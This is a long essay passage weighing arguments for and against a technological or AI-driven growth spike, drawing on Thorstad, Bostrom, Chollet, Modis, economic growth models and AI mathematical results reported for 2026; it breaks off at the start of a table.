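Some disagreements don't depend on terminology. One is whether ten million good scientists can make the discoveries that a much better mind would make. Another is what the world needs to build before growth can take off. Binder's version needs mines, power stations and tens of millions of robots, and anyone could see these being built. A self-improving program might need only the computers that one company already owns.

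AI could also become good at improving AI without becoming good at much else. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish the narrow abilities needed to improve AI from the broad ones that most jobs require. AI with only the narrow abilities might improve itself rapidly while the economy barely changed. By contrast, the economy takes off in Binder's calculation even though AI does not improve itself at all.

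He doubts that technology would stay fixed for long. Within a few doublings, machine minds would far outnumber human ones, and some of them would presumably work on AI. Human-level machines might therefore be enough to start a spike, but unless someone stopped them, they would probably build something smarter before the spike ended.

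## The case against any spike

Every argument for a spike depends on some process accelerating until it has transformed the world. Sceptics often accept that such a process could start but doubt that it could last long enough. Much of their reasoning about machines also applies to human-driven progress.

### Five doubts

The philosopher Thorstad (2024) argues against a spike in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. The hypothesis he disputes has three parts: the general intelligence of AI systems grows through self-improvement, this growth keeps accelerating, and it continues until machines are far more intelligent than humans and humanity's future depends on them. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but he disputes that their intelligence would grow in this way.

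Growth has to be extremely fast to fit the singularity hypothesis. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, the same increase would take 20 years. In a hyperbolic model of Bostrom's, the increase takes 17.9 months, and intelligence becomes infinite at 18 months.

Thorstad's first reason for doubt is that such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence, not just proof of physical possibility. How unusual the claim looks depends on what it is compared with. Someone who accepts Roodman's view that economic growth has historically been hyperbolic may find further acceleration unsurprising, though that history is about output, not intelligence.

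His second reason is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the slow, shallow fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. AI researchers might work faster, but they would also be left with the harder ideas. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, quotes Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen on a similar idea, the "complexity brake". Even if AI improved exponentially, progress could slow down if the problems it had to solve got harder even faster.

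Third, one slow step can hold up the whole process. New hardware, for example, needs mines, factories and power stations. Fourth, physics sets limits. Chips already get dangerously hot if engineers push too much energy through them, and some of their features are only about ten atoms wide.

The fifth reason is that more computing power has not brought proportionally more intelligence. The best chip had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Chess ratings and performance in Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration rose roughly linearly while computing power grew exponentially. If that pattern holds, exponential growth in intelligence would need computing power to grow faster than exponentially, and hyperbolic growth would need it to grow faster still.

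This last argument has a problem, because whether progress is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. Under the chess rating system, each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a program whose rating rises linearly is improving its odds exponentially. But anyone who predicts that intelligence will explode has the same problem, and Thorstad is right to ask them what they are measuring.

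### What Chalmers and Bostrom left out

Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing, who was only somewhat better at design than the average person but helped to design the computer, while the average person designed nothing comparable. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. He also argues that the example confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, and it isn't obvious that his machines could design anything.

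Bostrom's argument is more detailed. He starts from this equation:

rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is quality-adjusted design effort. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. If the AI does the design work, its effort is proportional to its intelligence I, and recalcitrance is constant, then intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom gets hyperbolic growth by assuming that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, which makes intelligence increase at a rate proportional to I².

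Bostrom's evidence that recalcitrance falls was roughly that computing capacity had doubled every 18 months under constant effort. But the effort was not constant. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and companies kept Moore's law going by spending far more. Computing capacity is also not the same thing as intelligence. I think this is Thorstad's most damaging point, because Bostrom's model produces hyperbolic growth only if recalcitrance falls.

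Bostrom also listed ways an AI might improve quickly, such as running on better hardware or reading the Library of Congress. Thorstad finds these plausible but doubts that they would produce large gains. He points out that humanity already has the Library of Congress and has made only limited progress with it.

In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) respond by separating a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend, and they offer evidence and a new model for the strong one. The abstract of a talk, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, makes a similar distinction. It calls the most extreme scenarios "highly improbable" but takes seriously the idea that self-improvement could quickly bring dangerous changes.

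The new model assumes twice as much computing power produces twice as much research effort. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that copies of one AI would all have the same blind spots. Kirk-Giannini replied by imagining a machine that duplicates Ava, a talented engineer. The copies all share her background, but a company that hires different engineers instead soon runs out of good ones. The commenter thought a large company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory".

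The hypothesis Thorstad disputes is also narrower than a spike. He sets aside economic versions of it as contentious but worth serious consideration. His second doubt, that ideas get harder to find, does not refute Erdil and Besiroglu's model, in which a growing number of machine workers makes up for that difficulty.

### Civilisation as the self-improving system

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", that civilisation is already a self-improving system and that it advances steadily. In his view, a brain can do little without a body, an upbringing, a language and tools that other people made, so improving the brain alone would soon stop helping. Mind Matters (2018) quotes him as saying that billions of human brains have come and gone, and none, working alone, has designed an intelligence greater than itself.

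That record is weaker evidence than it sounds. No single brain designed a jet airliner either, but civilisation did, and AI researchers have all of civilisation's tools. Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017) argued that a human brain copes with far more kinds of problem than a chimpanzee's, even if neither suits every possible environment. Surroundings cannot explain that difference. In the late 1940s, two American psychologists raised a chimpanzee called Viki at home like a child, and she learned to say only about four words.

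Chollet's claim that progress is steady, if true, counts against human-driven acceleration as well as AI-driven acceleration. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), he noted that the number of scientists had grown about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century. Yet he thought physics had advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the 50 years before.

Chollet explained this with a simulation. A new field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one at a time, each with 100 units of effort, and choose the most valuable set of remaining discoveries they can make with it. On average, the first researcher scored 801 points, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet took this to be an exponential decline. He concluded that exponentially growing resources would produce only linear progress, and that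 a self-improving AI with fixed computing resources would stagnate.

His numbers fit a square-root rule much better than an exponential decline, which would shrink each score by the same fraction. The first drop is 61% and the second is 21%. If total progress is proportional to the square root of total effort, and the first researcher scores 801, the next two should score 332 and 255. Under that rule, if effort grows exponentially, progress also grows exponentially, at half the percentage rate. An AI that put its growing intelligence back into research would improve at a constant speed until the field began to run out of discoveries.

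The simulation supports Chollet's view that self-improvement need not explode, but not his prediction that it would quickly stagnate. Its main assumption is that each field has a limited stock of discoveries. Readers were told to take the model as "something you've read on a random blog".

### The lower half of an S

Rabbits in a fenced field multiply at a steady percentage rate while there is plenty of grass. As their number approaches what the field can feed, growth slows and then stops. The physicist Theodore Modis thinks every apparent explosion is the beginning of a curve like this. The simplest equation for it is:

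dX/dt = aX(1 − X/M)

Here X is the number of rabbits, M is the ceiling and a is the initial growth rate. While X is far below M, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. By the time X reaches 13% of the ceiling, the matching exponential is 15% too high, and most people could see the difference. X can then grow only about sevenfold before it reaches the ceiling.

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) looked at American oil production, transistors per chip and world population. He judged that each began to seriously affect society when it reached between 7% and 13% of its ceiling. If that holds generally, a trend that is already changing the world can grow at most fourteenfold from there, which is too little for a singularity by the middle of this century.

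World population growth has indeed slowed, but Modis's other examples have grown more than he forecast. His curve for all the oil ever produced in the United States required yearly production to keep falling, but fracking more than doubled it between 2008 and 2024. He expected transistors per chip to increase less than eightfold before levelling off. The newest chip on his graph had about 3.1 billion, and the 2022 chip in Thorstad's comparison has about 37 times as many. He also put the ceiling for Internet use in the United States at 72% of the population, and about 73% of the whole world is now online.

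These forecasts failed because a fitted curve cannot account for a new method, or a way of joining several chips into one. Kurzweil likewise answers the S-curve objection by saying that a new S-curve starts as the old one flattens. Modis replies that the whole chain of S-curves must form a larger S. That is surely true in a finite world, but it doesn't establish how high the larger curve goes. If its ceiling is a million times the present level, people living through the steep part will experience a spike.

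Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) mocks forecasters who expect growth to start slowing just when they make their forecasts. (A sigmoid is an S-curve.) Official energy outlooks predicted year after year that solar power growth would level off. In early 2026, a team from the Wharton business school predicted a bend in a well-known graph of AI capabilities, and the next model released did not fit their curve.

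Extrapolating exponential trends is also risky. Modis calculated that if historical milestones were arriving exponentially faster, 2025 alone would have had more of them than the twentieth century. Few people would say it did.

### The slowest task

Suppose a project takes 100 days. AI becomes able to do 80 days' worth of the tasks instantly, but people must still do the other 20 days' worth, one task after another. The project now takes 20 days, a fivefold speedup. Making the AI a million times more intelligent would not shorten it further unless the AI could also take over some of the remaining tasks.

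Economists call those remaining tasks weak links. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, however well everything else worked. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's observation that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) explains that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

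Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out how much an economy would gain if machines did some of its tasks infinitely well:

new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here s is those tasks' share of GDP, and σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. With σ at 0.3, the value they use, infinitely good software, which accounts for about 2% of GDP, would raise output by less than 1%. Infinitely good automation of half of all paid labour, which accounts for a third of GDP, would raise output by just under a fifth.

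By this formula, perfecting 80% of the economy would only double output, whereas the 100-day project went five times faster. The results differ because people on the project can start the next one as soon as they finish, while the formula leaves all workers in their old jobs, so those whose tasks disappear add nothing elsewhere. It understates how much output would grow if many of them moved to the remaining work.

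One reply is that the human share of the work can keep shrinking. A project that is 90% automated can go at most ten times faster, one that is 99% automated can go at most a hundred times faster, and one that is fully automated has no such limit. If AI halved the human share every two years, the maximum speed would double every two years.

Jones and Tonetti agree that this matters, and estimate that the human share of tasks in American business fell from 67% in 1950 to 19% in 2023. They got these shares by asking ChatGPT to research them, which they call a "heroic measurement". The share halved about every 40 years, yet economic growth did not speed up. So a shrinking human share is not enough to bring a spike unless it shrinks much faster than before or disappears altogether.

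In their full model, in which workers can change jobs, long-run growth depends heavily on whether machines can do the last few tasks. Growth becomes explosive if machines can eventually do everything, but if people must always do 3% of tasks, it eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which the model assumes people get better at those tasks. When machines improve at the average historical rate for business, the two outcomes would be indistinguishable for the next 75 years. Income per person in 2060 would be only 13% above its present trend.

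In the March 2026 version of the model, income becomes infinite around 2060 if machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry and can eventually do every task. Jones and Tonetti call this explosion "notably slow", but many people who expect a singularity would consider 2060 soon enough.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor reports that growth in the economists' fastest scenario reaches 13% a year by 2040, but expects at least 30% because automation will come sooner than the economists assume.

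There is another problem with using this model to rule out a technological spike. In the model, research uses the same mixture of goods and services as everything else, so a slow task anywhere also slows research. The model's examples of jobs that people may keep for decades include running a kindergarten and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, but a chip designer doesn't have to wait for either. In reality, technology could advance quickly in some fields while care work held back GDP.

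### From invention to use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, however quickly the technology improves. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products, and they argue that only adoption changes how people live and work.

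Their main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electrification hardly showed up in productivity figures. Factory owners who only installed electric motors gained little. To gain more, they had to rearrange their buildings around production lines, and then change how they hired, trained and managed workers.

Safety slows adoption further. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play games by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better driving produces better data, but their development has taken more than two decades because cars can kill people. Hospitals have also learned to be careful. One tool for detecting sepsis used whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for it as an input. The tool did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in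 hospitals.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI might speed up AI research without limit, but they think a gradual increase in automation is more likely. They also doubt that AI will far outperform people in most fields. They prefer to talk about power, the ability to change one's surroundings, which people have always used technology to increase. In their view, AI will add to that power while people remain in control.

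As a test, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on LessWrong, disputes both predictions but concedes that their view is probably closer to right than wrong on whether work will be unrecognisable by 2035. Mathematics fits their view less well than it did in 2025, because AI has now proved results that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

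Those proofs do not affect their argument about adoption. Their later guide to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) maintains the thesis and presents it as a worldview. When the disappointing release of GPT-5 won them new supporters, they said that one product was a poor reason to change sides. They plan to publish a book on the subject in 2027, according to 4o4 AI's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*.

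The electricity example is less reassuring if machines can build new workplaces from scratch. Edison's customers had to rearrange old factories. In Binder's robot economy, where physical output doubles about once a year, most factories would soon be a year or two old, and builders could design them for robots from the start. An AI company can also adopt its own inventions the day it makes them. So adoption delays are a good reason to expect a slow start in hospitals, courts and schools, but a much weaker one inside an AI laboratory.

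### Which doubts apply to people?

Someone who doubts that AI could produce a singularity cannot always argue that human-driven progress would produce one instead, because the same objections can apply to both. New discoveries are as hard for people to find as for AI, progress on an S-curve levels off whoever is doing the work, and hospitals are slow to adopt human inventions too. Chollet's evidence of steady progress comes entirely from human science and applies to AI only by analogy.

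Weak links limit human-driven progress more than progress driven by machines. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the slow tasks are the ones people do, so progress cannot remove the limit without machines that replace people in those tasks. Better tools can speed up everything else, but people still have to read, decide and train their successors.

Other objections apply only to AI. If intelligence grows more slowly than computing power, that limits self-improving software but not a growing population of scientists. Thorstad's replies to Chalmers and Bostrom also concern only AI. Someone convinced only by these objections could consistently expect a human-driven spike, but would have to explain where the extra researchers will come from now that people in richer countries have fewer children.

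## What greater intelligence adds that greater numbers do not

Adding researchers, human or artificial, can produce a spike only if researchers of that quality can make the necessary discoveries. People who think a singularity requires superior minds doubt that ordinary researchers can, arguing that superior minds could achieve things no number of ordinary minds ever would. Some add that only superior minds could make the future unknowable.

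A 1999 chess game shows why numbers might not be enough. Kasparov, then world champion, played over the Internet against more than 50,000 people, who discussed each move and voted on it. The crowd played far better than most of its members could have alone, and Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game. He still won, after four months and 62 moves.

### Speed, numbers and quality

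Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes speed superintelligence (a fast human-like mind), collective superintelligence (a very capable group), and quality superintelligence (a mind at least as fast as a human one and vastly smarter).

Thinking faster can shorten some tasks that adding people cannot. Suppose a proof takes a mathematician ten years because each step depends on the one before. A thousand mathematicians would not finish it a thousand times sooner, but one who thought a thousand times as fast would finish in under four days. Extra people help most when a job divides into parts that they can do at the same time and check separately. Bostrom gives the examples of building a space shuttle and running a hamburger chain.

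Bostrom illustrates quality with Marcel Proust's novel *In Search of Lost Time*. He doubts that an office building full of hack writers could produce its equal. He also points out that elephants and whales have larger brains than humans do, so brain size alone cannot explain why only humans developed advanced technology.

Vinge made a similar distinction in 1993. He called a human-equivalent mind that merely ran faster "weak superhumanity", and asked readers to imagine speeding up a dog's mind: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He thought "strong superhumanity" would be profoundly different from a fast human mind, though he found it hard to say how.

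The dog example shows that speed cannot make up for every difference between minds. It is less clear whether people have a similar limit because, unlike dogs, they can write down what they learn and build on it. Bostrom thinks that any of his three forms of superintelligence could eventually create the other two. If so, when a discovery required a better mind, a large population of human-level machines could build that mind first, and the discovery would only be delayed.

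### When beginners can replace an expert

Standard economic models of research add everyone's work into a single total, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that under such a model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and uses a model in which an AI cannot do some research tasks at all until it becomes more capable, however many copies are running.

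Adding people who work independently helps only if some of them have a chance of success. Suppose one student in a thousand would have the idea that a project needs. If 3,000 students work independently, the chance that at least one has it is about 95%. But if the idea is beyond every student, even three million will not find it.

Greater numbers also help more when people can recognise partial progress. Suppose a proof has ten steps, each of which one mathematician in ten would find. If everyone can tell when a step is right, a group of 50 has about a 95% chance of completing the proof, because whoever finds a step can pass it on. If nobody can tell until all ten steps are in place, each mathematician has to find all ten alone, with a one in ten billion chance of success.

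Tadepalli's example is a stronger objection to large numbers of weak AIs than to large numbers of strong ones. The owner of a human-level AI would copy the best researcher available. A million copies of Radford would be a much more capable workforce than a million students, though they might still share Radford's blind spots.

### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics is a good test of what greater intelligence adds, because many of its problems stayed open for decades while able people worked on them, and programs such as Lean can check a proof line by line. In 2026, AI solved some of the most famous of these problems.

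On October 6, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture can be described in terms of colouring a map under a long list of rules, each linking two regions so that the colour of one fixes the colour of the other. Roughly, the conjecture is that it is NP-hard to distinguish maps where some colouring obeys 99% of the rules from maps where no colouring obeys more than 1%. This means that no fast method can always tell them apart unless fast methods exist for a huge range of other problems that seem intractable.

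In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports the first reactions of his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years. Proofs in this area often rely on an error-correcting code, which writes information redundantly so that a checker can catch mistakes by reading only a few symbols. Moshkovitz said the AI had used a strange recursive construction to invent a "completely new bizarre code", which was neither of the two codes a specialist would expect. She found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help, and suspected that a more natural code might give another proof.

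Moshkovitz was describing a new idea, but people were having related ideas at about the same time. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced* (2026) reports that rumours of the proof reached Dor Minzer, an expert on the conjecture at MIT, on September 11. Minzer and two graduate students had already proved a weaker relative, the 4-to-1 games conjecture, with a new code of their own. Three days later they put a 95-page paper online, according to *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). OpenAI's result was stronger, but the human proof makes it hard to argue that the problem was beyond human minds.

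OpenAI's October release also contained a faster way to multiply square matrices, which are tables of numbers. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps to multiply two tables with n rows each. Over several decades, people lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and the AI lowered it to 2.25. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying two tables with 10,000 rows each would take a trillion steps with the schoolbook method, about 3 billion with the best method people had found, and 1 billion with the AI's method.

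Aaronson noted that the new method took a "completely different approach" from the earlier ones. In November, OpenAI released an AI proof that no method can have a lower exponent, as Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). Many researchers had expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2, so the AI did more than work out the details of an expected result.

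AI also proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns a function that governs how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Brumfiel (2026), in *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution*, asked whether anyone would ever understand the proof. Until people do, they can know that it is correct without knowing which of its steps, if any, depends on a new idea.

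Experts had a clearer view of a result from May, when an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the result innovative because it used ideas from a distant part of mathematics, and reported that people substantially improved on it within weeks. Making such a connection may take wide reading more than depth. An AI has read far more mathematics than any one person, but two specialists from the two fields might have made the same connection by talking to each other.

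### New ideas or more searching?

Aaronson says that many of his colleagues had been getting close to solving one of the problems in the October release, and that nobody had seriously doubted the answer to another. But the answer to a third, a problem about quantum computers that he had helped to pose in 2007, was the opposite of what most experts expected.

In a June article that Willison (2026) quotes, the mathematician Terence Tao predicted large collaborations in which people would do the creative parts and AI would do most of the technical work. If Moshkovitz is right about the new code, AI was doing some of the creative work by October.

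Quantity probably mattered too. A company can run many copies of a model on many problems and publish whatever succeeds. Some of the output was careless, and 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of sign errors and patched 14 others the day after the release. (The Unique Games proof has a version that Lean has checked.)

When an AI proves a conjecture that people have long failed to prove, this is weaker evidence of superior intelligence than it looks, because the AI may just have done more work. If 200 specialists had worked full time on the Unique Games Conjecture from 2002 to 2026, they would have put in 4,800 person-years. A million copies of a human-level AI could do as much in under two days. We also can't tell from the finished proof how the AI found it, because a construction that came from one flash of insight can look exactly like one found by trying a million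 variants.

A better test would be to give an older, weaker model a thousand times as much computing time and see whether it also found the proof. If it did, greater numbers would be enough for this problem. If it made no progress however long it ran, the newer model would have an ability that greater numbers cannot supply.

AI has produced ideas that surprise leading experts, but the evidence so far does not show that any of these results was out of reach for a large enough group of good mathematicians with enough time. A spike, however, depends on how quickly results arrive, and a proof that people would have found in 2060 still speeds up mathematics if an AI finds it in 2026.

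### The opaque wall

Vinge's case for unknowability began with science fiction writers who tried to extrapolate technology carefully and, Vinge wrote, increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". Stories about galactic empires had once seemed to need superhuman characters, and now even stories about empires of a few planets did.

Vinge supported this with an analogy. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people can imagine the results of an action before taking it, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Machines that ran such simulations even faster would leave us as far behind as we have left the lower animals. This analogy is about speed, and to argue that we could not understand these machines, he used a different one, comparing people next to superhumans with goldfish next to people.

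In 1998, Hanson invited 34 people to criticise Vinge's idea of the singularity. Thirteen commented, and Vinge replied to them (Hanson, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). More and Vita-More (2013) published comments by eight of the 13 in *The Transhumanist Reader*.

Vinge borrowed the word "singularity" from physics for a place where a simple, smooth model fails and a more complicated description has to replace it. He replied to Broderick that he did not claim anything would become infinite, so his singularity does not need a curve that turns vertical.

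In his comment, Bostrom separated three claims that people tend to combine: that technological change becomes extremely fast, that someone creates superhuman AI, and that nobody can predict anything beyond a certain date, except perhaps what follows directly from physics. He accepted that the first two might come true without the third. He also pointed out that if nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody would have reason to try to make it turn out well, because no action would have a foreseeable effect.

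He predicted that a superintelligence would probably spread through space in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light. He also expected that if several superintelligences competed, economics would help predict their behavior, and that if their makers gave them particular values and made no serious mistake, those values would largely determine what the world became.

Hanson disputed the goldfish comparison. He argued that a goldfish fails to understand us because it cannot think abstractly at all, whereas people can and have already worked out general theories of language, logic and computation that apply to minds very different from their own. He also argued that groups manage systems too complex for any one member to understand fully.

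Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this, though his intuition still favoured the strong claim. He described a superhuman that people might find fairly easy to imagine. Its conscious part would be no deeper than a person's, but a vast amount of unconscious processing would give it extraordinarily good intuition. He retreated to the milder claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable", which Hanson said was hard to object to.

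Max More, a philosopher of human enhancement, doubted that the world would change fast enough to call it a singularity. A human-level mind running at high speed would still have to wait for experiments and work with slower people and companies. He thought millions of such minds could bring swift improvements, but he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". His objection is more about speed than understanding, since a slowly changing world could still contain minds that baffled us.

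### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky makes the strongest version of the unknowability claim in his essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He bases it on the example of Deep Blue, whose moves you could predict only by playing chess at its level. This is nearly true by definition, because if you could always predict its moves, you could play them yourself and be just as strong.

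But you can still predict who will win. Under the chess rating system, a player rated 800 points above an opponent can expect to score about 99 points in 100 games. A beginner who knows no openings can look up the two ratings and bet on the stronger player with great confidence.

Yudkowsky made this point himself in a 2008 essay, "Belief in Intelligence". When a friend drives you to the airport in a strange city, you may not be able to guess any of the turns, but you expect to arrive. A strong player's unpredictability also differs from randomness, because someone who picks legal moves at random is at least as hard to predict but will lose.

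This kind of prediction requires knowing what the player is trying to do and how good it is at doing it. In chess, the rules set the goal. If a program might be trying to lose, or to make pretty patterns with the pawns, you can't predict the result from its strength. So people who knew a superhuman AI's goals could foresee some of what it would bring about without understanding any of its methods. If they were wrong about its goals, its ability would make their predictions worse, because it would be better at producing a result they did not expect.

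Vinge had made a prediction of this type, suggesting that after the singularity, any goal that people could state and objectively measure would be attainable. But he accepted that the physicist Michael Nielsen, another of the commentators, had given good examples of clear goals that would remain impossible. Nielsen expected that even a dominant AI could not signal faster than light, and pointed to a computing problem that mathematicians had proved no computer can solve efficiently. He added that settling the big open questions about computation would reveal more such limits.

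AI has since settled some of those questions. The lower bound on matrix multiplication means no superintelligence will ever find a method with an exponent of 2.2. The Unique Games proof likewise rules out whole families of better approximations, unless fast methods exist for all NP-hard problems of this type. These limits leave a superintelligence plenty of room, but we know they will still hold beyond Vinge's wall.

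### Did anyone foresee the human revolutions?

The future can be unpredictable even without superior minds, since people have mostly failed to foresee the changes that other people brought about. No one planting grain 10,000 years ago could have expected writing, taxes or cities of a million people. In 1798 the economist Thomas Malthus argued that population growth would always push ordinary people back towards bare subsistence, shortly before this stopped being true in Britain, where he lived.

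Experts have made bad predictions over much shorter periods. In a speech in September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech and, by his own account, thought of the nuclear chain reaction soon afterwards.

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a general reason for such failures in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). Nobody can predict the content of a future discovery, because anyone who could would already have made the discovery. This argument has the same form as the one about the chess computer, but the discoverer does not have to be smarter than the forecaster.

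Prediction can fail even without new discoveries. Sandberg's survey, which More and Vita-More also include, describes a model of a market in which buyers and sellers keep adjusting to each other. For some patterns of supply and demand, the price becomes chaotic, and any error in a forecaster's starting figures grows exponentially. If the error doubled every year, a 1% error would reach 100% in under seven years. If the market ran twelve times as fast, this would take under seven months. A faster market therefore becomes unpredictable sooner, even if the people in it are no more intelligent than before.

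### Too fast or too deep

Human revolutions were hard to foresee, but people could understand them afterwards. A baby born 10,000 years ago and brought up today could presumably learn to program a computer, but a goldfish could never learn. If superhuman technology were as far beyond people as programming is beyond a goldfish, they would not understand it even with a complete explanation and unlimited time.

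Losing track of events is much easier and requires only speed. Aaronson counted 372 major results in OpenAI's October release and said that people had so far understood almost none of them. If a team of specialists needed three months to work through each result, one team would need 93 years to work through them all. Human-level AI could cause this just by writing faster than people can read.

None of the 2026 proofs has clearly gone beyond human understanding. Moshkovitz made progress by asking an AI to gather claims scattered through the paper, and she thought people had a lot to learn from the proof. Maier reports that outside researchers have already produced their own proof of the faster matrix multiplication method. So far, mathematicians seem to face a huge amount of difficult reading, as one would expect from Hanson's view of human understanding.

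Unpredictability therefore requires smarter-than-human minds only in its most extreme form, where people could never understand what had happened. If a singularity just means that events move too fast for anyone to follow and plan for, machines no smarter than people could cause one by working fast enough. Unaided human progress has also repeatedly surprised the people living through it.

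## Whether research keeps paying enough to accelerate

Better AI makes research more productive, but each improvement also uses up an idea, and the remaining ideas are usually harder to find. However quickly machines work, their progress will keep accelerating only if the gain in productivity outweighs the added difficulty. Good assumed that it would. Economists have an equation for weighing the two effects, and by late 2026 they had begun to put numbers into it.

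### Jones's equation

Jones proposed the equation in 1995 to describe technology in general:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. Ord explains the other symbols:

- L is the number of researchers.
- δ (delta) is the productivity of one researcher.
- λ (lambda) shows how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many people get twice as much done. If λ is ½, they get only 1.4 times as much done, because they duplicate each other's work. Economists normally assume that λ is at most 1.
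- β (beta) shows how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers improves technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, that percentage halves each time technology doubles.

With λ at 1 and φ written for 1 − β, this is the equation that Kremer took up. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = δ × L^λ / A^β

A fixed number of researchers (L) cannot sustain even exponential growth, because the growth rate falls as technology (A) rises. If L grows by 1% a year, technology eventually grows by about λ/β per cent a year.

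That ratio, λ/β, is called the returns to research, r. If r is 2, technology doubles twice each time the total research ever done doubles.

### Eighteen times as many chip researchers

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues compared research effort with results in a range of industries, products and firms. Everywhere they looked, effort was rising and research productivity was falling. Their best-known example, which Thorstad used against Bostrom, is that doubling the density of a computer chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

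Chip density doubled roughly 21 times between 1971 and 2014, or about once every two years. If research effort grew 18-fold over that period, each doubling took only about 14% more researchers than the one before, which makes r about 5.

Erdil and Besiroglu used an r of about 0.32 for the American economy, which means that the total research ever done must grow almost ninefold for productivity to double.

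Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but at very different rates. The eighteenfold rise shows that chip companies could not have kept Moore's law going with a fixed staff. But if each doubling also doubled the research workforce, the workforce would grow much faster than the difficulty, so progress would not necessarily slow down.

### When the product does the research

AI could enlarge the research workforce in this way. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, and let C be the computing power that a company devotes to running AI researchers. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many researchers, so L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

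dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If C is fixed, this is the standard growth equation, with an exponent of 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates when the exponent is above 1, which happens when λ is greater than β, or when r is above 1. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent. The two numbers differ, but both pass 1 at the same point.)

Each doubling of A multiplies research output by 2^λ and makes the next doubling 2^β times as hard, so the next doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before, so the next three take 10.4, 9.1 and 7.9 months. If r is 0.8, each takes about 15% more time, so the next three take 13.8, 15.8 and 18.2 months.

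| Years from start | Efficiency if r = 0.8 | Efficiency if r = 1 | Efficiency if r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
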